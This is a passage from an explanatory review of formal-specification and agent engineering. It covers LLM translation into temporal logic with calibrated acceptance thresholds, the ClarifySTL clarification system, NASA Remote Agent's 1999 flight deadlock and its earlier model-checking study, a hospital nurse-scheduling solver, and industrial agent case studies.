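where the designer chooses α. This is a share of all instructions, including those whose translations the program withholds. Among the accepted formulas, the share of errors can be higher. Suppose the translator is wrong 20% of the time and α is 5%. With a perfect score, the program could accept all the correct formulas and a few wrong ones, 85% of the total, and about 6% of those it accepts would be wrong. With a useless score, it could accept only a random 25%, and 20% of those would be wrong. The guarantee holds in both cases, since 25% × 20% is 5%. A designer who read it as "at most 5% of the formulas I receive are wrong" would be mistaken by a factor of four.

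The accuracy of the score therefore matters a lot. Wang and colleagues measured how often a score rates a wrong translation as more suspicious than a correct one, where guessing would give 50%. For STL formulas written by GPT-5.2, the result was about 66% when the score came from comparing repeated translations and about 63% when it came from translating back into English. For a language about spatial relations, with a different translator, both methods reached about 87%.

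The number of calibration examples also limits which thresholds the program can use. A threshold that would accept L wrong formulas among n examples is allowed only if (L + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α. With 99 examples and α = 5%, the program can accept at most four wrong formulas. With fewer than 19 examples at the same α, no threshold is allowed, and the program withholds every formula.

### Asking the user what they meant

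A translator cannot recover information that the sentence does not contain. *ClarifySTL* (Fang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes vague requirements, which lack a detail such as a number or a time limit, from ambiguous ones, which have several possible meanings. The system first checks for vagueness, asks the user for any missing details and rewrites the requirement. It then checks for ambiguity. To decide what to ask, it generates several candidate formulas, translates them back into English and compares them.

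In their example, a user writes that if signal x₁ exceeds 0.2 between seconds 10 and 150, signal x₂ "will decrease for the next 30 seconds". The system asks by how much x₂ should decrease, and the user answers 0.5. It then asks when the 30 seconds start, and the user answers that they start the first time x₁ exceeds 0.2. The final formula is

F[10,150](x₁ > 0.2) → G[0,30](x₂ < 0.5).

The questions are sensible, but the formula reflects neither answer. The user asked for a decrease of 0.5, but the formula requires x₂ to be below 0.5. Under the paper's definition of G, the interval from 0 to 30 starts at the beginning of the run, so if x₁ first exceeds 0.2 after 100 seconds, the formula restricts x₂ during the first 30 seconds instead of between seconds 100 and 130. To move the interval, the second condition would have to be inside the first operator, as in G[10,150](x₁ > 0.2 → G[0,30](x₂ <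 0.5)), though this version applies every time x₁ is above 0.2, not only the first time.

Fang and colleagues tested the system on two datasets, DeepSTL and STL-DivEn. Their main measure, "formula accuracy", is the share of symbols that match the reference formula position by position. The system scored 67% and 71%, compared with 53% and 57% for the best earlier method. The generated and reference formulas agreed on 83% and 85% of sample signals. Neither measure is the share of requirements that the system translated correctly. For requirements with a known defect, human judges found that 92–98% were translated correctly after clarification, depending on the type of defect.

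Graduate students and researchers with at least three years of STL experience answered the questions. They would know why a question about the start of an interval matters, but an ordinary user might not.

General-purpose models were poor at detecting when a question was needed. On Fang and colleagues' own test set, five models, including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, correctly classified between 43% and 55% of requirements as ambiguous or unambiguous. Three computer science students achieved 72%, and the system's specially trained detector achieved 93%. The detector had an advantage because GPT-4o had produced the ambiguities in both the detector's training data and the test set, using the same instructions.

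Asking questions did not always help. When the five general-purpose models did both the asking and the translating, all of them scored higher on DeepSTL than without questions, but lower on STL-DivEn. Fang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that interactive methods perform better. A poor question can focus on a detail that was already clear, and the rewritten requirement may then be worse than the original.

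Users may find questions about behaviour easier to answer than questions about formulas. For the delivery task, the system could ask, "May the robot deliver the pass before it has been to street 4?" A user who has never seen temporal logic can answer this, and the answer settles which of the two readings is right. Siu and colleagues similarly recommend showing people example runs along with the rules. But a system that finds its questions by comparing candidate formulas won't ask about a mistake that all the candidates share.

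## What agents and schedulers in use have shown

Some mistakes appear only when a system has to work with real equipment and staff. NASA published a detailed record of one such system, Remote Agent, which controlled the Deep Space 1 spacecraft for parts of one week in May 1999.

### Flying a spacecraft by goals

Controllers usually send a spacecraft a long sequence of timed commands. Remote Agent received goals instead, such as running the ion engine for at most 12 hours. Bernard, Dorais and colleagues (2000), in *Remote Agent Experiment*, describe its three components:

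- The planner turned goals into a timed plan. Its model of the spacecraft included constraints, for example that the camera must point at an asteroid to photograph it, so the planner added any turn that a picture required.
- The executive carried out the plan by breaking each task into smaller steps and finally into commands. Its goals were states to maintain for a period. If a device had to stay on and went off, the executive tried to switch it back on.
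- The diagnosis component, Livingstone, compared commands and sensor readings with a model of the hardware. It worked out which combinations of working and broken parts were consistent with the readings, and suggested repairs. If repairs failed, the executive could ask for a new plan.

Flight rules were constraints that every plan had to meet. The agent had no deontic rules, so it could not represent an obligation that was in force but broken.

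### A signal at the wrong moment

Remote Agent took control on Monday 17 May. It made a new plan when a simulated fault left the camera switched on, and it started the ion engine. At about seven the next morning, the team noticed that Remote Agent had not switched off the engine as expected. The spacecraft was healthy, but its executive had stopped carrying out the plan. The team collected data, ended the run with about 70% of the test's objectives achieved, and found the cause by late afternoon.

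Two threads, which are parts of a program that run at the same time, were waiting for each other. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, reproduce the faulty code. One thread, A, kept a count of the signals from the other, B, so that it would not stop to wait if a signal had arrived while it was busy. The deadlock came about in four steps:

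1. A checked the count, found no new signal and decided to wait.
2. Before A began waiting, B sent a signal, which had no effect because A was not yet waiting for it.
3. A began waiting for the signal that had already come.
4. B waited for A's next signal, which A would send only after waking up.

The fix is to put the check and the wait in a critical section, which is code that other threads cannot interrupt. Without one, the program fails only if a signal arrives in the brief gap between the check and the wait. Bernard and colleagues report that this never happened in thousands of opportunities on the ground.

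This was a concurrency fault in a goal-driven agent. The plan was sound, but the executive stopped partway through it. The case is therefore evidence about the software that runs an agent's goals and plans, not about how well designers write obligations and permissions.

The engineers wrote a fix, but the mission's managers decided not to send it because it had not been tested enough and the fault was unlikely to recur in a short run. On Friday the agent ran a new six-hour scenario that the team had designed and tested overnight. A message about the engine was lost on its way to the agent, so the agent's estimate of the engine's state became wrong. The team had known this could happen but had considered a safeguard outside the scope of the experiment. The error was harmless, and the agent achieved the remaining objectives.

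### The same mistake two years earlier

In April and May 1997, NASA researchers checked part of the executive with the model checker Spin. They spent about 12 person-weeks reducing about 3,000 lines of Lisp to a 500-line model by hand, then about a week checking it. A typical run took at most 20 seconds.

The researchers checked code that managed locks on properties of the spacecraft. For example, a task that needs the camera on locks that property so that no other task can turn the camera off. A monitoring process compares the locked properties with the spacecraft's state and stops the affected tasks if a property no longer holds. The researchers checked that every task releases its locks before it ends, and that whenever a locked property fails, every task relying on it eventually stops.

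The analysis found five errors. One violated the first requirement, three violated the second, and the fifth only made the program run some code twice. According to Havelund and colleagues, the developers acknowledged that testing would not have found these errors.

One of the five had the same form as the later fault in flight. The monitoring process checked for new events and, if it found none, began to wait. If a property failed between the check and the wait, the process missed it. The researchers recommended a critical section around both steps. But the code that deadlocked in 1999 belonged to another part of the executive, and programmers wrote it after the 1997 study ended. The study therefore did not cover it, and the recommendation did not prevent the same mistake there.

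After the flight, the researchers tried to find the fault without being told where it was. They received the code on a Friday. One group read it and picked out about 700 suspicious lines, and a second group modelled the suspect code in Java. By Sunday morning their tool had reported the deadlock. It helped that they knew the failure involved communication between two processes, and that members of both groups recognised the pattern from 1997. The experiment shows that a model checker can quickly confirm a suspicion, but people had already done much of the searching.

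### Problems with the planner

The deadlock was one of many faults. Bernard and colleagues count 580 problem reports in the two years before the flight, of which 233 concerned the planner. About 45% of the reports on the planner were about its model of the spacecraft.

Many planner problems appeared in the last four months, after formal testing had ended. In most of them the planner worked correctly but could not find a plan in the time allowed. The testers had assumed that turning the spacecraft took at most 20 minutes, but it could take over an hour. Managers had also shortened the main scenario from six days to two, which removed the spare time between activities. One problem depended on a particular combination of three time and duration values, but the automatic tests covered only pairs.

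The planner might have to make a new plan at any of the 172,800 seconds in the two-day scenario. The team could not test them all, so it identified 25 moments at which the structure of the plan would change and ran 88 tests at, near and between them. The tests revealed two more bugs. Winikoff and Cranefield later hoped that patterns like these 25 changes would make agents easier to test, though here it took people who knew the model well to find them. The analysis also showed that the planner would still fail at about 0.5% of starting times, so the team prepared a procedure for continuing the experiment if that happened.

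Repairs were also risky, because every change required another round of tests. From January 1999 a review board had to approve each change. It rejected 18 of 66 requests, including six of the last ten. The team sometimes left a known bug in the program and restricted the scenario to avoid triggering it.

Bernard and colleagues also found that changing the models could have unexpected effects, for instance because parts of a model relied on conflicting assumptions that nobody had written down.

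### Preferences that nobody had stated

A hospital in Japan had a similar problem with unwritten knowledge. *The ASP-based Nurse Scheduling System at the University of Yamanashi Hospital* (Nabeshima, Banbara and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that draws up four-week schedules for wards with 15 to 40 nurses. The program only proposes schedules, which head nurses review and can change before use.

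The program's hard constraints include each nurse's number of working days, minimum staffing and requests for particular shifts. Its soft constraints include avoiding a single working day between days off. Some rules have both a strict limit and a preferred one. Each ward ranks its soft constraints, and the solver minimises the penalties in lexicographic order.

The penalty for understaffing a shift is the square of the shortfall. One shift short by three nurses adds a penalty of 9, while three shifts each short by one add 3 in total, so the solver spreads a shortage out where it can. The description suggests that the same applies to working too many days in a row, but the printed program records a separate violation of size 1 for each extra day. One nurse working three extra days therefore adds a penalty of 3, the same as three nurses each working one. A head nurse would have to notice and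 correct a schedule that gives one nurse all the extra days.

The system can also relax hard constraints when no schedule satisfies them all, and it then ranks them above every soft constraint. Nabeshima and colleagues generated 50 test problems to resemble the hospital's, and 60% had no solution until the system relaxed hard constraints. In these tests, staff preferences ranked above staffing levels. If "staff preferences" includes requested shifts, as it appears to, the solver would leave a shift short by any number of nurses rather than deny one request.

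To build the model, Nabeshima and colleagues showed head nurses a typical set of rules for Japanese hospitals and asked what to add or remove. They then spent about a year refining the model for the obstetrics and gynaecology wards. Every four weeks they generated a schedule, a head nurse pointed out anything unacceptable or unnatural, and the researchers changed the rules. They say that head nurses' implicit knowledge often emerged only when the nurses saw a schedule.

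Nurses who used the system then found further gaps. Some wanted to avoid especially demanding sequences of shifts, and others wanted night shifts and consecutive days off distributed more fairly. In response, the researchers added soft constraints that place weekly days off next to requested leave and share the workload more equally. Both preferences seem obvious in hindsight, but the researchers added them only after people had used the system.

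Nabeshima and colleagues consider their model inherently incomplete, so they gave head nurses tools for editing schedules. A head nurse can change a shift, lock parts of the schedule, clear other parts and restart the solver. The solver tries to keep the remaining assignments but may change them. With a one-minute limit, this method improved the schedules faster and with fewer changes than methods that penalize each change. Over an hour, the changes accumulated, so a longer search can give the head nurse more to review.

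An edit applies to particular nurses and dates and does not add a general rule, so the same unwanted pattern can return in the next schedule unless somebody changes the model.

Head nurses reported that scheduling took less work, and nurses found it easier to ask for leave. The paper gives no figures for either effect. Its abstract calls the system successfully deployed, but according to the main text, six of the hospital's 19 wards are trying it out.

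### Surprises in a box factory

*Crossing the Agent Technology Chasm* (Munroe, Miller and colleagues, 2006) presents nine case studies of companies' use of agents, based on interviews with experts from the companies involved. Winikoff and Cranefield introduce their study of BDI testing with the paper's remark that extensive tests were mandatory and agent systems "often yield surprises".

The remark comes from a project that did not use BDI agents. The consultancy Eurobios had simulated a cardboard-box factory, with simple "if … then" rules for the machines and staff. Munroe and colleagues took the general point about surprises from a magazine article and wrote that agent systems "may" behave in unexpected ways, but the quotation omits "may". The remark is weak evidence about BDI programs, though the project does show how hard testing can be. The simulation used live company data without recording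 it, so the developers could not repeat a run to investigate a problem. Its stock levels also differed from the real ones, partly because plant managers had privately agreed with a customer to move some delivery dates.

One of the surprising results was useful. The factory had to choose between a customer whose orders had high profit margins and one with low margins that wanted to place a large new order. The simulation favoured dropping the high-margin customer, because it placed rush orders on Thursdays that often led to expensive weekend work. The program was working properly, and people were surprised because they had not understood the factory.

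Another of the nine projects did use BDI agents, to simulate how tiredness or caffeine affects soldiers' decisions. In demonstrations, non-experts struggled to write accurate tactics and to understand why the system behaved as it did. The developers could not test the agents in combat, so they compared the results with those of other models already checked against experiments on people.

Munroe and colleagues say that companies used agents for simulation and optimisation to advise people, not to control operations. Staff could therefore reject a bad recommendation before it did harm, and such mistakes may never have been recorded. The case studies were also meant to promote wider use of agent technology, and Munroe and colleagues describe the collaborations as successful. The case studies do not show how often agent projects failed.

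### Conflicting accounts of one fault

Several participants wrote about the Remote Agent deadlock, but their accounts differ. In *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives*, JPL, which ran the mission, credits the agent itself with providing all the clues to the fault. Bernard and colleagues write that engineers worked it out from data the spacecraft sent back. Ron Garret, who worked on the project, recalls in *Lisping at JPL* (2002) that the team managed to "debug and fix" the fault during the flight, but according to NASA's report the fix was never sent to the spacecraft. Pecheur, in *Model Checking for Autonomy Software*, tells an audience that verification had found the bug two years earlier, although the faulty code did not exist then.

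The accounts also disagree about whether the experiment succeeded. Bernard and colleagues report that it achieved 100% of its objectives. Garret (2012), in *The Remote Agent Experiment*, calls it a technological success but "a political disaster".

Readers can compare these versions because several people published their own. The only account of the nurse scheduler comes from the people who built it, and information about the commercial projects comes mainly from interviews with suppliers.

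None of these records includes a comparison group. NASA did not fly the same mission with conventional software, so the 580 problem reports cannot show whether a logic-based agent is more or less reliable. The hospital could find out more easily by comparing complaints and corrections in the six trial wards with those in the other 13.
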